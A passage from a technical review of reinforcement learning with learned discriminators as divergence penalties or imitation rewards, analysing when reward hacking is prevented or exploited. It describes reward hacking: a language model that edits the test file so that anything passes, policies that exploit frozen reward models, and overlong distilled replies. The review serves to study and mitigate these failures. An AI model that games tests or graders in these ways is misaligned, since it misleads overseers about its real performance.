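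The formula also provides a check on a discriminator's estimate of χ². Liu and colleagues prove that χ² can never be smaller than G², which developers can measure without a discriminator. If a policy's average proxy reward is three standard deviations above the reference's, χ² must be at least 9, so an estimate of 2 is wrong. The proof also holds for any other measured feature. In the two-state traffic example, the time spent stopped rises from 10% to 50%, a gain of 1.33 standard deviations. Squaring this gives 1.78, which is exactly χ². With more states, the check gives only a minimum, so it can show that an estimate is too low but can't confirm that one is right.

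The max-min policies had the best worst-case rewards. This is partly by construction, because they were trained to maximize that score. In the continuous tasks, the score also leaves out the pairs that the discriminator marks as unseen. In a more independent test, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of weights for the reward features at each level of correlation with the proxy and averaged each policy's reward over them. The max-min policy had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations in both the traffic and pandemic tasks. ORPO with the longer discriminator training had lower variance than the original ORPO in both tasks. Its average was also higher at nearly every correlation in the pandemic task, but only at correlations of about 0.7 and 0.9 in traffic.

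Liu and colleagues also tested a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It did best when this assumption was right and less well when the true reward used features missing from training. Developers can also inspect this version's worst-case weights to see which parts of the proxy are most open to hacking.

### When no penalty weight works

Even a correct estimate doesn't help if the good policy is too far from the reference, or the hacking policy too close. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested for this problem in four gridworlds. They trained a reference policy in a safe version of each world, usually one without the opportunity to hack. They then trained a hacking policy on the observed reward and a good policy on the true one. They measured the distance between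 policies using occupancies from 1,000 runs of each, without a discriminator.

For each of ten random seeds, they asked whether any penalty weight would rank the good policy above both of the others. Let J be the observed reward and D the divergence from the reference. The good policy beats the reference if

λ < (J_good − J_ref) / D_good,

and, provided that the hacking policy is further from the reference than the good one, it beats the hacking policy if

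λ > (J_hack − J_good) / (D_hack − D_good).

Suppose the observed rewards are 2 for the reference, 4 for the good policy and 10 for the hacking policy. If the good policy's divergence is 2 and the hacking policy's is 5, the penalty weight must be below 1 for the good policy to beat the reference and above 2 for it to beat the hacking policy, so no weight works. If the hacking policy's divergence were 12, any weight between 0.6 and 1 would work. For a workable weight to exist, the hacking policy must add more divergence per extra unit of observed reward than the good policy does. If the hacking policy is closer to the reference than the good policy and also earns more observed reward, no weight can work.

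The table shows the percentage of seeds for which a suitable weight existed. Opryshko and colleagues made the policies random in two ways. "Soft" policies choose actions with higher estimated value more often, and "5% random" policies usually take the best action but occasionally take a random one.

| Policy and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
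| Soft, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, no penalty weight worked. The true reward is +1 per step for a diamond and −1 for a rock, but a switch changes the observed reward for a rock to +10. This false reward is so large that a weight high enough to rule out the hack also rules out the good policy, and a better discriminator could not fix this.

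The test is limited because it ranks only three policies, while training with a penalty might produce a policy between them that improves on the reference without hacking. The results also depend heavily on how the policies choose actions, as Absent Supervisor shows. Counting visits avoids the need for a classifier but still leaves sampling error, which can be large for chi-squared when the reference seldom visits a state.

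The choice of reference policy also matters. In Opryshko and colleagues' Tomato Watering experiments, a suitable penalty weight existed for at most 30% of seeds, yet ORPO worked very well in Laidlaw and colleagues' version of the same gridworld. Laidlaw and colleagues used a reference trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions added. It was already close to the good policy, so a penalty could keep the robot away from the hack without blocking improvement. Opryshko and colleagues' reference was trained in a world without the hack and was further from the good policy.

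Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that filters what a system learns from, instead of penalizing distance from a reference. Before the system learns from a new experience, it trains two copies of itself, one with the experience and one without, and uses its current estimate of long-term reward to compare them. It rejects the experience if learning from it would lower that estimate. In their gridworlds and simulated robots, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward. But the method needs initial data free of hacking, and it too relies on a learned estimate. In one version without the rejection step, the policy's predicted reward rose far above anything achievable while its true reward collapsed.

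Developers can also correct the proxy itself. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) ask people to compare the behaviour of a policy trained on the proxy with that of a reference policy, and use the comparisons to learn a correction. The correction mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that the proxy overrates. In Rocks and Diamonds, this kind of correction could remove the false reward for rocks, so the good policy would no longer have to outscore policies that earn it.

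## What adversarial imitation learning shows

In the reward-hacking experiments, either the proxy reward or the discriminator could cause a policy to behave badly. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) has no proxy reward, so if the policy still behaves badly, the cause is the discriminator, the formula that turns its output into a reward, or the reinforcement learning itself.

### The game and its solution

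In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) treat imitation as a game between a policy and a discriminator over the logistic loss. The discriminator lowers the loss by distinguishing the policy's state-action pairs from an expert's, and the policy raises it by making its pairs harder to distinguish. Training alternates between the two, as in ORPO, with one gradient step on the discriminator and a deliberately small policy update in each round.

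A perfect discriminator's loss depends only on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policy's occupancy measure and the expert's, so the policy can raise that loss only by bringing the two closer together. Only one policy has any given occupancy measure, so a policy that matched the expert's occupancy measure exactly would act exactly like the expert. The log ratio would then be zero everywhere and GAIL's reward would be 0.69 at every point, so changing the policy would not increase its reward.

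This argument depends on the discriminator having access to the expert's whole distribution, but a real one has only a finite set of demonstrations. Ho and Ermon point out that matching those exactly would force the policy to avoid every state-action pair missing from them. When states are continuous, a policy will almost never land exactly on a recorded point. A discriminator that memorized the recorded points could therefore perfectly separate the policy's data from the demonstrations, whatever the policy did. GAIL works only if the discriminator generalizes, giving similar outputs for similar behaviour.

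In the original experiments it did. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each from experts trained by reinforcement learning. On most of the harder tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid it matched the expert with every dataset size, while behavioural cloning, which learns to predict the expert's action in each state, never passed 60%. The method is ten years old, but Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, still count adversarial methods as one of the two main branches of learning from recorded states and actions.

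### Features the policy cannot change

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that GAIL could fail because of details unrelated to the task. They trained simulated robot arms from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. In one task the robot had to lift a red block, and a harder version added two irrelevant blocks to the table. The robot scored one point for each step on which the task was solved, up to 200.

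At first, the discriminator can tell the policy's images from the demonstration images because the policy moves clumsily. As the policy improves, that difference shrinks, and the discriminator has to rely on other differences. With the extra blocks on the table, it reached perfect accuracy by memorizing the 100 starting arrangements in the demonstrations.

Żołna and colleagues checked this by recording 25 more demonstrations that the discriminator had never seen. It classified them as the robot's own behaviour, although its scores for the training demonstrations approached 1. GAIL also did much better when they started the robot's training episodes from arrangements copied from the demonstrations, so that memorizing those arrangements no longer helped the discriminator.

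The new demonstrations showed that the discriminator's estimate was wrong, but the policy did not exploit the error. The blocks are in place before the robot acts, so it can't gain by choosing an arrangement that the discriminator scores highly. The discriminator rejected good and bad attempts alike, which left the policy with nothing to learn from. To imitate the extreme case, Żołna and colleagues gave every expert image a reward of 1 and every image from the robot a reward of 0. The robot learned nothing with the extra blocks, but on the simple lifting task it still earned about half as much reward as with their own method, probably because its training memory also contained the demonstrations.

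In another experiment, changing the colour of the gripper in the demonstrations made GAIL's performance fall again. The robot could not change its own gripper's colour, so the true divergence between its data and the demonstrations stayed at its maximum however well it lifted the block. The discriminator correctly distinguished the two sources, but the divergence it estimated was unhelpful for training.

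AIRL's reward formula can preserve more of the signal about behaviour than GAIL's, but only if the discriminator has learned that signal. If colour and behaviour are independent, their log ratios add up. Suppose that colour contributes 8 and that better behaviour lowers the other part from 3 to 0. AIRL's reward, which is minus the log ratio, would rise by 3, while GAIL's would rise from 0.00002 to 0.0003. But a discriminator that used colour alone would already have a loss of only 0.0007, so training would put almost no pressure on it to learn about behaviour, and even AIRL's reward would then contain little of that signal.

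Żołna and colleagues propose a remedy called TRAIL, which uses the first ten images of each episode, before the robot or the human has done anything relevant. If the discriminator can tell the robot's early images from the human's at least half the time, training reverses its loss on them, so the discriminator unlearns the irrelevant differences. TRAIL also ends training episodes early once the robot starts to look successful. The table shows the best average score in the first 12 hours of training, for TRAIL and for a version of GAIL with the same early stopping. "Augmented" means training on randomly cropped, rotated and recoloured images.

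| Task | GAIL, augmented | GAIL, plain | TRAIL, augmented | TRAIL, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 165 | 115 | 155 | 165 |
| Lift with extra blocks | 30 | 5 | 180 | 10 |

With the extra blocks, neither remedy was enough by itself. TRAIL also requires developers to know which part of the data can differ only in irrelevant ways. This is easy in a lifting task, where they can use the opening images, but may be hard when an agent's first moves already matter.

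Removing information from the discriminator carries the opposite risk. The main experiments in *TAD* compare a robot's joint positions with the teacher's one frame at a time. A motion played backwards contains the same frames as the original, so even a perfect discriminator of this kind would give it full reward.

### Features the policy can change

A policy that can influence the irrelevant feature may be able to exploit it. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, illustrate this with a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels by the picture's background. If the camera operator is rewarded for making the two kinds of picture look alike to this classifier, the camera may end up pointing at scenery with no animal in it. An imitating policy could likewise settle into states that the discriminator rewards but that have little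 to do with the task.

In their remedy, Ovinnikov and Buhmann assume that truly informative features stay equally informative across settings, such as different demonstrators. They add a penalty equal to the squared derivative of the discriminator's loss with respect to a common factor that multiplies all its logits. This penalizes the discriminator when rescaling its logits would lower its loss in some setting.

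They tested the penalty on a simple navigation task with four penalty strengths, four training schedules and two reward formulas, 32 combinations in all. It improved the average score in 16 combinations and worsened it in the other 16, so the results don't support the consistent benefit they report.

The results on simulated walking robots are better. With ten demonstrations and GAIL's discriminator, the penalty raised a four-legged robot's average score from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304, although the scores varied widely. For a two-legged "half-cheetah", the score rose from 942 to 2,353, still far below the expert's 9,019. Ovinnikov and Buhmann did not measure which features the discriminator used in these tasks. Their account of estimator exploitation is therefore plausible but not directly confirmed here, and the gains may come from ordinary regularization.

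One of their results shows a different problem with judging imitation by task score. On Hopper, a one-legged robot that must keep its balance, GAIL without the penalty scored 3,080. The expert it was copying scored only 1,710, so something other than imitation must have helped.

### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

GAIL's always-positive reward, which favours long episodes, is one possible source of such help. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, demonstrated this on Hopper with an untrained discriminator that gave every state-action pair a probability of one half, and therefore the same reward. The policy still scored around 1,000 without using any demonstrations, which was about a third of the expert's score and better than behavioural cloning.

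The same bias is harmful when the expert finishes quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues describe a task where the expert goes from start to middle to goal, but a policy can also step back from the middle to the start. Suppose the policy steps back once and then finishes. The table gives the share of each kind of action and its reward from the best possible discriminator.

| Action | Expert's share | Policy's share | D_ref | GAIL reward |
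|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| Middle to start | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, these rewards add up to 1.78 for the expert's route, 2.44 for the route with the detour, and 34.8 for going back and forth forever.

Retraining the discriminator does not solve the problem. If the policy finishes on a fraction f of its visits to the middle, the reward for finishing becomes ln(1 + 1/f), which grows as finishing becomes rarer. But this reward must reach 34.5 before finishing is worth as much as carrying on, which requires f to be about 10⁻¹⁵. The policy therefore almost never reaches the goal, even though the discriminator is perfect throughout.

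The problem therefore comes from both the reward formula and the way training treats the end of an episode. Ho and Ermon's argument for exact imitation assumes a task that never ends. Kostrikov and colleagues restore that assumption by adding an absorbing state, which Orsini and colleagues later adopted. The policy enters this state when the episode ends, and the discriminator scores it too. Once the policy matches the expert, each step in the absorbing state earns a reward of 0.69, like every earlier step, so the policy gains nothing by delaying the end.

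The correction was tested on a simulated arm that had to reach a block in as few steps as possible. With 600 human demonstrations and GAIL's usual reward, the policy failed completely, but with the correction it learned quickly.

AIRL's reward can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily recognizes the policy, so most rewards are negative. As with ln D_ref, the policy then gains by ending the episode. A 2025 comparison by Chirra and colleagues suggests that this problem persists. AIRL did slightly better than GAIL on simulated robots, where every episode lasted 1,000 steps, but poorly on small video games that could end early. ln D_ref also did poorly on the games. Chirra and colleagues think early endings are the likely reason.

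### How strong the discriminator should be

GAIL needs a discriminator strong enough to detect bad behaviour but not so strong that it memorizes the demonstrations. The largest study of this balance is still Orsini et al. (2021), which varied more than 50 design choices over ten tasks. It used 11 demonstrations per task and kept only every twentieth state-action pair, so 11 episodes of 1,000 steps would leave 550 points to represent the expert.

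On every task, the best results came from a small discriminator with a single hidden layer. Without a regularizer that acts inside the network, the discriminator's best learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Orsini and colleagues suspect that such slow learning itself acts as regularization. A well-tuned discriminator needed little or no explicit regularization on the four easiest tasks, but explicit regularization mattered more on the harder ones.

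Two other findings show the damage a poor discriminator can do. On the humanoid task, adding demonstrations to the policy's training data, as some methods do, made performance much worse, even with only one expert sample for every 256 of the policy's own. Orsini and colleagues suggest that an overfitted discriminator may give the demonstrations too high a reward. When they started from a policy trained by behavioural cloning, it usually deteriorated quickly. The discriminator and the network that estimates long-term reward both started out random, and their early outputs pulled the policy away from what it had learned.

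An undertrained discriminator is also a concern for language models. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a single discriminator update per policy step leaves the reward noisy and open to reward hacking. Its method therefore updates the discriminator several times per step, reuses samples from earlier policies, and clips each token's reward.

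A discriminator that is too weak can miss large differences between a policy's actions and the expert's. In a robotics experiment, *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, November 2026) applied GAIL to Klask, a table game in which each player moves a magnetic peg to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. The expert never commanded a speed above 0.2 metres per second in either direction, but the GAIL policy commanded its limit of 1.0 on 99.65% of steps. It played passively, drifting towards the centre, and its episodes ended with a peg in a goal more often than those of a cloned policy.

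A discriminator that only checked whether the command exceeded 0.2 would have been right about 99.8% of the time. The actual discriminator was right 55% to 60% of the time, and its loss was about 0.68 per sample, barely below the chance level of 0.693. It had learned something useful, because its logit was higher for positions closer to the ball. But the logit changed by less than 0.1 over the whole range of distances, which changes the reward under GAIL's formula by less than 0.05 per step.

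One reason may be that Sohm and colleagues stopped updating the discriminator whenever it correctly classified more than 75% of the policy's samples, to prevent it from becoming too strong. That rule could have kept the discriminator from learning a difference that was almost perfectly reliable.

Of all the failures so far, this one looks most like estimator exploitation, because the policy ended up where the true density ratio was enormous and the estimate was close to 1. But a nearly flat reward could also leave a policy at the speed limit if it got there by accident. Comparing the discriminator's reward for fast and slow commands in the same positions would help to distinguish these explanations. Sohm and colleagues suspect that the discriminator used speed as a shortcut, but that is hard to reconcile with its low accuracy unless the policy reached the limit only late in training. They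 evaluated only one trained GAIL policy and do not present the result as a general limitation of GAIL.

### Artificial and human demonstrators

Much of the evidence for adversarial imitation comes from copying other trained policies, because researchers can generate as many demonstrations from them as they like. Orsini and colleagues concluded that such demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones. When they trained a robot hand to open a door and hammer a nail, the best settings for human demonstrations had smaller discriminators, lower learning rates and more regularization than those for artificial ones. Giving the discriminator the expert's actions as well as the states helped with most artificial demonstrators, but training on human demonstrations worked better without the actions.

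Human behaviour is harder to match, partly because a person may pause to think, so the same state is sometimes followed by a movement and sometimes by nothing. The human demonstrations also varied in length, some lasting more than 200 steps, while the policy's episodes always lasted 200. The policy could not have matched the human occupancy measure even in principle. Orsini and colleagues suspect that GAIL's formula did best on these tasks because the Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded, so no single mismatch can dominate.

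These differences do not all come from the demonstrators being human. The episode lengths reflect how the researchers collected the data, and some of the hammering demonstrations scored so low that they were probably failures. With only two tasks, the study can show that conclusions may change with the demonstrator, but not which ones will change on other tasks.

The source of the demonstrations also mattered in *SynthDemo-RL* (2026), which fine-tuned robot models by supervised learning on either human demonstrations or successful synthetic ones, with the same number of episodes and training budget. The average success rate was 97.7% with the human data and 56.7% with the synthetic data. The two sets differed in how the robot moved, and the synthetic teacher often ran into its control limits until the researchers restricted its speed to human levels. The comparison did not use a discriminator,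 so it does not test Orsini and colleagues' advice about discriminators.

Memorized block positions and the bias towards long episodes also caused trouble with human demonstrations, not only with artificial experts.

### What theory guarantees

Theorists measure success by the imitation gap, the difference between the expert's expected total reward and the policy's. Since the true reward is unknown, they take the largest gap over a class of reward functions. In adversarial imitation, this class contains the rewards that the discriminator can represent. If the largest gap is small and the true reward belongs to the class, the policy does almost as well as the expert.

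A simple version of the guarantee follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can stray from the true average. Suppose the class contains M reward functions, scaled so that the total for an episode lies between 0 and 1, and the learner has N independent demonstrations. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

imitation gap ≤ gap measured on the demonstrations + √(ln(2M/δ)/(2N)).

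With a million reward functions and δ = 5%, the last term is 0.03 for 10,000 demonstrations, 0.30 for 100 and 0.89 for 11. The guarantee is therefore almost vacuous for 11 demonstrations, the number in Orsini and colleagues' study, although GAIL often works well with so few. Halving the term takes four times as many demonstrations. Increasing the number of reward functions from a million to a trillion raises the term for 100 demonstrations only from 0.30 to 0.40. A neural network can represent infinitely many functions, so proofs replace M with a covering number, which is the size of a finite set that approximates the class, like the one in Liu and colleagues' guarantee.

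A small class of reward functions makes the guarantee tighter but may leave out the true reward. Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with two older methods whose rewards were weighted sums of fixed features. On the four-legged robot, both older methods produced policies worse than choosing actions at random. A large class has the problem seen in the block-lifting task, where a network that could read block positions from an image could also memorize 100 block arrangements.

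The inequality holds for all M functions at once, so it still applies when the discriminator's reward depends on the demonstrations. Adversarial training needs this because it reuses the same demonstrations in every round. If a rare expert behaviour happens to appear too often in those N episodes, every new version of the discriminator is trained on the same sampling error. More training episodes provide more information about the learner's policy but none about the expert.

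In *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (September 2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues prove a faster rate despite this reuse. Their algorithm runs the policy for K episodes and updates the reward after each one, always with the same N demonstrations. It penalizes the average squared reward over the expert's and the policy's behaviour, as well as the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy. For fixed penalty strengths, the gap in this regularized objective shrinks in proportion to 1/K + 1/N, apart from logarithmic factors and terms for the richness of the function classes. If all constants were 1, then with 100 demonstrations, increasing the number of training episodes from 100 to 10,000 would lower the gap from 0.02 to 0.0101, and further training could not bring it below 0.01.

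The squared penalty explains the improvement from 1/√N to 1/N. Suppose the learner's reward differs from the best one by an amount x. Sampling noise can make this reward look better by about x/√N, while the penalty makes it look worse by αx²/2, where α is the penalty's strength. The net advantage is greatest at x = 1/(α√N) and equals 1/(2αN) there. To apply this argument to a reward chosen from reused data, Zhou and colleagues first bound the sampling error for every pair of functions in a finite covering set, and only then insert the learned reward as one member of the pair.

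The result does not give the same rate for the ordinary imitation gap. The penalties change which policy is best, and weakening them makes the bound worse. If the squared penalty puts equal weight on the expert and the policy, lowering α from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the factor in front of the 1/N term by about 45. Zhou and colleagues summarize earlier work on the ordinary gap with a general class of policies. It shows that behavioural cloning can achieve a rate of 1/N when the expert always takes the same action in a given state, but only 1/√N in the worst case when the expert's actions vary, as human actions do.

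## Frozen and continually retrained discriminators

A discriminator estimates the density ratio for the policy that supplied its training samples, but the next round of policy training changes that policy. Developers can freeze the discriminator and let its estimate go out of date, or keep retraining it on new samples, so that any samples that exploit its mistakes become part of its training data.

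### How retraining removes an exploit

In the earlier example of the car on the ramp, with λ = 1, suppose the discriminator has seen few stopped cars and puts the log ratio for "stopped" 1 nat too low. The car gains by stopping more, and the share of time it spends stopped on the ramp rises from 23% towards 45%. But a continually retrained discriminator sees these stops as training samples labelled "policy". In a batch of 1,000 samples from each source, about 450 of the policy's samples show a stopped car, against 100 of the reference's. The retrained discriminator therefore gives a log ratio of ln 4.5, or 1.50, where the old one gave 0.50. This lowers the adjusted reward for stopping from 2.50 to 1.50, below the 2.49 for moving, and the car starts moving again.

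The correction comes only after the policy has made use of the error, and a slow discriminator delivers it later still. A frozen one never does. In fact, freezing causes trouble even if the discriminator was perfect at the time. Let p₀ be the policy at the moment of freezing, so that the frozen logit is ln(p₀/q). For any later policy p,

KL(p‖q) = policy average of ln(p₀/q) + KL(p‖p₀).

The frozen discriminator supplies only the first term. It omits the second, KL(p‖p₀), which is positive for every policy p that behaves differently from p₀, so the penalty is too low by exactly that amount.

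If developers freeze the discriminator while the car still drives like the reference, every logit is zero and the car ends up always stopped. Its true divergence is then 2.30 nats, but the estimate is zero. If they freeze it when the car is stopped half the time, the car ends up never stopping, and the exact objective is 1.89 instead of the 2.16 it could reach. A frozen penalty is a fixed reward, so nothing discourages the policy from spending all its time where that reward is highest.

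Developers could add the missing term for a language model, because they can compute KL(p‖p₀) from the two policies' token probabilities. For the car, they would need another learned estimate.

### Frozen and joint training in text distillation

Ye and colleagues compared frozen and continually retrained discriminators in Generative Adversarial Distillation, their method for training a student model to imitate a teacher, here GPT-5-Chat, from its written responses. In both versions, the student first spent one epoch, a pass over about 200,000 prompts, learning to predict the teacher's responses. For the frozen version, the researchers then held the student fixed, trained a discriminator on its responses for two epochs, froze the discriminator and trained the student against it. In the other version, the discriminator trained alongside the student during the first epoch and through two more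 epochs of adversarial training.

After about 300 steps against the frozen discriminator, the student wrote replies of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's. The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, averaged 329 tokens per reply on test prompts from the same collection. Reply length did not jump this way when the student and discriminator were trained jointly. Ye and colleagues describe joint training as stable for thousands of steps, but the whole run had about 2,400 steps, and a third of those were warm-up.

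The difference is large, but it comes from a single comparison, with no repeat runs reported. Joint training may also have drifted in the same direction, though much less. A 14-billion-parameter student averaged 322 tokens per reply before distillation and 439 after it, which moved it further from the teacher's average. For each experiment, Ye and colleagues also picked the best-scoring checkpoint whose replies had an acceptable length, which suggests that some checkpoints produced replies of unacceptable length.

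The long replies could have two explanations. The discriminator may have scored them too highly because it had seen few of them, which would be an ordinary estimation error. Or the teacher may have written long replies more often than the warmed-up student did. Even a perfect discriminator would then have scored them highly, and the student would have kept lengthening its replies because the frozen ratio did not reflect how much the student had already changed. Scoring a fresh set of long replies from the teacher and the warmed-up student would help distinguish the two explanations.

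### A frozen reward model in mathematics

A similar collapse happens with reward models that judge correctness instead of resemblance. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to solve math problems, using a reward model that compares each solution with a reference answer. With the reward model frozen, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached about 58% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, then fell below 52% around step 120 as its training reward jumped to nearly 1. The paper's results table lists this policy at 29.7%, compared with 54.6% before reinforcement learning, so its accuracy presumably kept falling.

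*Cooper* also updates the reward model at every step. A rule-based checker picks one of the policy's correct solutions, another language model rewrites it to make the answer wrong, and the reward model learns to score the correct solution above the rewritten one. With these updates, the policy finished at 58.05% on MATH500, and its training reward stayed around 0.5.

The frozen reward model was 89.4% accurate on a benchmark of solutions from many models, and the updated one stayed at about 89.7% throughout. Benchmark accuracy therefore hardly distinguished the reward model that the policy exploited from the one that it didn't. This would be expected if the errors that matter occur on solutions that only an optimized policy produces.

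*Cooper* is only an analogy for a retrained discriminator, though. Its updates bring in outside information about which answers are right, whereas a discriminator's labels record only where a sample came from. Its wrong examples are correct solutions rewritten to be wrong, rather than the policy's own exploits, so the correction doesn't work quite like the one in the car example. Using the rule-based checker alone as the reward gave 57.55% on MATH500, so most of the benefit was available without a learned reward.

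### An exploit that appeared and disappeared

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, observed a policy that began to hack its reward and then stopped. In their task, a language model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target value. The model returns two files, its solution and the test that checks it. It is supposed to leave the test unchanged, but it can also earn the reward by editing the test so that anything passes.

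The reward is the test result, 1 or 0, multiplied by the probability a discriminator assigns to the files having come from the demonstrations. Another language model, o4-mini, wrote those demonstrations, and 10% of them contain the hack, which is to edit the test. With the test result as the only reward, the policy soon stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the test instead. With the discriminator, hacking rose around step 30 and then fell to a final rate of about 1%, while true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

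Damani and colleagues suggest that once hacking became common, the discriminator learned to treat hacks as a sign that the policy had written the answer. The timing fits, but the final rate of hacking is lower than this explanation predicts. Suppose the discriminator could tell only whether an answer was a hack, and 1% of the policy's passing answers were hacks. Since 10% of the demonstrations are hacks, the best classifier would give a hack a probability of 0.1/0.11 = 0.91 of being a demonstration, and an honest solution only 0.9/1.89 = 0.48. Hacks would again earn more reward than honest solutions, and the rate should climb back to at least the demonstrations' 10%.

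The penalty on hacks must have stayed higher than an up-to-date density ratio would have made it. The policy's hacks may have looked different from o4-mini's, or the discriminator may still have been training on hacks from around step 30, because the method stores old samples. In that second case, the out-of-date estimate worked better than an accurate one would have.

The experiment also compared the discriminator with an exact KL penalty, under which the hacking rate stayed above 96% at every weight tested. But the largest weight was 0.01. If the fine-tuned reference hacked as often as its demonstrations, switching to hacking every time would add about 2.3 nats of divergence, which at that weight would reduce the reward by about 0.02, while passing every test would raise it by about 0.8. A much larger weight might have prevented the hack, but with some limit on what the policy could learn.

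Results on this task were considerably worse when Damani and colleagues added the discriminator's output to the test result instead of multiplying the two. With addition, a hack kept its full reward of 1 for passing the test, regardless of the discriminator's output.

### Update rates

Retraining the discriminator more slowly or more quickly can cause different failures. In *On-Policy Adversarial Flow Distillation for Autoregressive Video Generation*, Luo, Qian and colleagues (2026) varied only the discriminator's learning rate. Their student model generates each part of a video conditioned on the parts before it, and learns from completed videos by a commercial model, Seedance 2.0. The discriminator scores the student's videos, and training moves the student towards the higher-scoring ones and away from the lower-scoring ones.

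At learning rates of zero and 10⁻⁶, the reward on the student's videos quickly approached its maximum of 1. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, it stayed near zero for the whole batch, so it barely distinguished better videos from worse ones. Only the two rates in between, 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, gave a gradual rise. The workable range was narrow, and rates five times below or above it failed.

The sweep measures the discriminator's reward, not the quality of the videos. A reward near 1 means that the discriminator scored the student's videos highly, and Luo and colleagues infer from how fast the reward rose that the student achieved this without closing the gap to the teacher. The run at zero differs from the frozen version in the text experiment because its discriminator started as a general model of video preferences and, without updates, would never have learned to distinguish this teacher from this student.

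A discriminator can also start too far behind the student. When Ye and colleagues skipped the discriminator's warm-up, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0 on the main test, compared with 50.8 for the full method and 49.2 for training only to predict the teacher's responses. They attribute the lower score to an imbalance that left the discriminator unable to give useful feedback. Making the discriminator larger than the student didn't help. A student with 3 billion parameters scored 48.9 with a discriminator of its own size and 47.8 with one of 7 billion.

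When a retrained discriminator corrects a policy late, the correction can overshoot. In a story-writing task, Damani and colleagues first gave the discriminator the full text of each story. It relied heavily on story length, which swung widely during the policy's training. Replacing each story with a short description of its plot, style and tone made training steadier, probably because the description omitted length.

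### Updating only when the policy has caught up

Some developers use a measurement to decide when to retrain the discriminator. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a policy to play chords under a live melody without knowing the upcoming notes. The task reward measures how well the chords fit the melody. Policies trained on it tend to repeat a few safe chords, which fit almost anything and bore the musicians. A discriminator trained on real chord sequences provides a second reward, using GAIL's formula, −ln(1 − D_ref).

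For the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator was updated once every five policy updates. After that, it was updated only when its average reward over the last three policy updates exceeded 1.0. This happened 27 times in the remaining 800 policy updates, for a total of 67 discriminator updates.

The threshold of 1.0 is higher than the average reward a perfect discriminator could give, though the paper doesn't mention this. A perfect discriminator's reward at a point is ln(1 + q/p). The average of q/p over the policy's samples is at most 1, and the logarithm is concave, so the average reward can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69. Sampling noise aside, an average above 1.0 therefore means that the discriminator is wrong in the policy's favour. The rule retrains the discriminator only when there is clear evidence that it underestimates the divergence, and leaves smaller errors uncorrected, however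 long they last.

The table gives results for melodies from the test set and from a separate collection that the policy never trained on. Harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity is roughly the number of distinct chord patterns.

| Training | Harmony, test | Diversity, test | Harmony, new collection | Diversity, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
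| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Original chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony, and the diversity gain held across three random seeds. Twelve experienced musicians also found that the policy adapted more quickly than an earlier system and felt more in control. That comparison is weaker evidence for the discriminator because the earlier system had less training data and no term encouraging variety. The experiments also don't include a frozen discriminator or one updated at every step, so they support using a discriminator but provide little evidence about the rule for updating it.

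One variant did hack the reward. Without the rule-based penalties for badly formed output, the policy produced sequences that broke the format for writing chords, although none of the real sequences did. A competent discriminator should have recognized these. But even then, under GAIL's formula, a policy that matched the real chords would have lost only about 0.69 in reward by switching to malformed sequences, and the gain in task reward may have been larger. Restoring only the penalty for invalid sequences stopped this.

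Damani and colleagues instead retrain the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest batch falls below 80%. This keeps it from becoming too strong but can delay a correction. If accuracy is measured only on the policy's answers, and the discriminator recognizes all of the ordinary ones but none of the hacks, hacks can grow to 20% of the batch before retraining resumes. The same kind of delay may have affected the Klask experiment, which used a limit of 75%.

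### Forgetting and replay

Once retraining has driven the policy away from an exploit, new batches no longer contain it. The discriminator may then stop detecting the exploit, and the policy can benefit from it again. In the car example, this cycle repeats forever if the car fully optimizes its behaviour before each retraining and the discriminator is trained only on the latest samples. After a round of constant stopping, the discriminator associates stopping with the policy, so the car switches to constant driving. The next discriminator's training data contains no stops by the policy, so the car returns to constant stopping.

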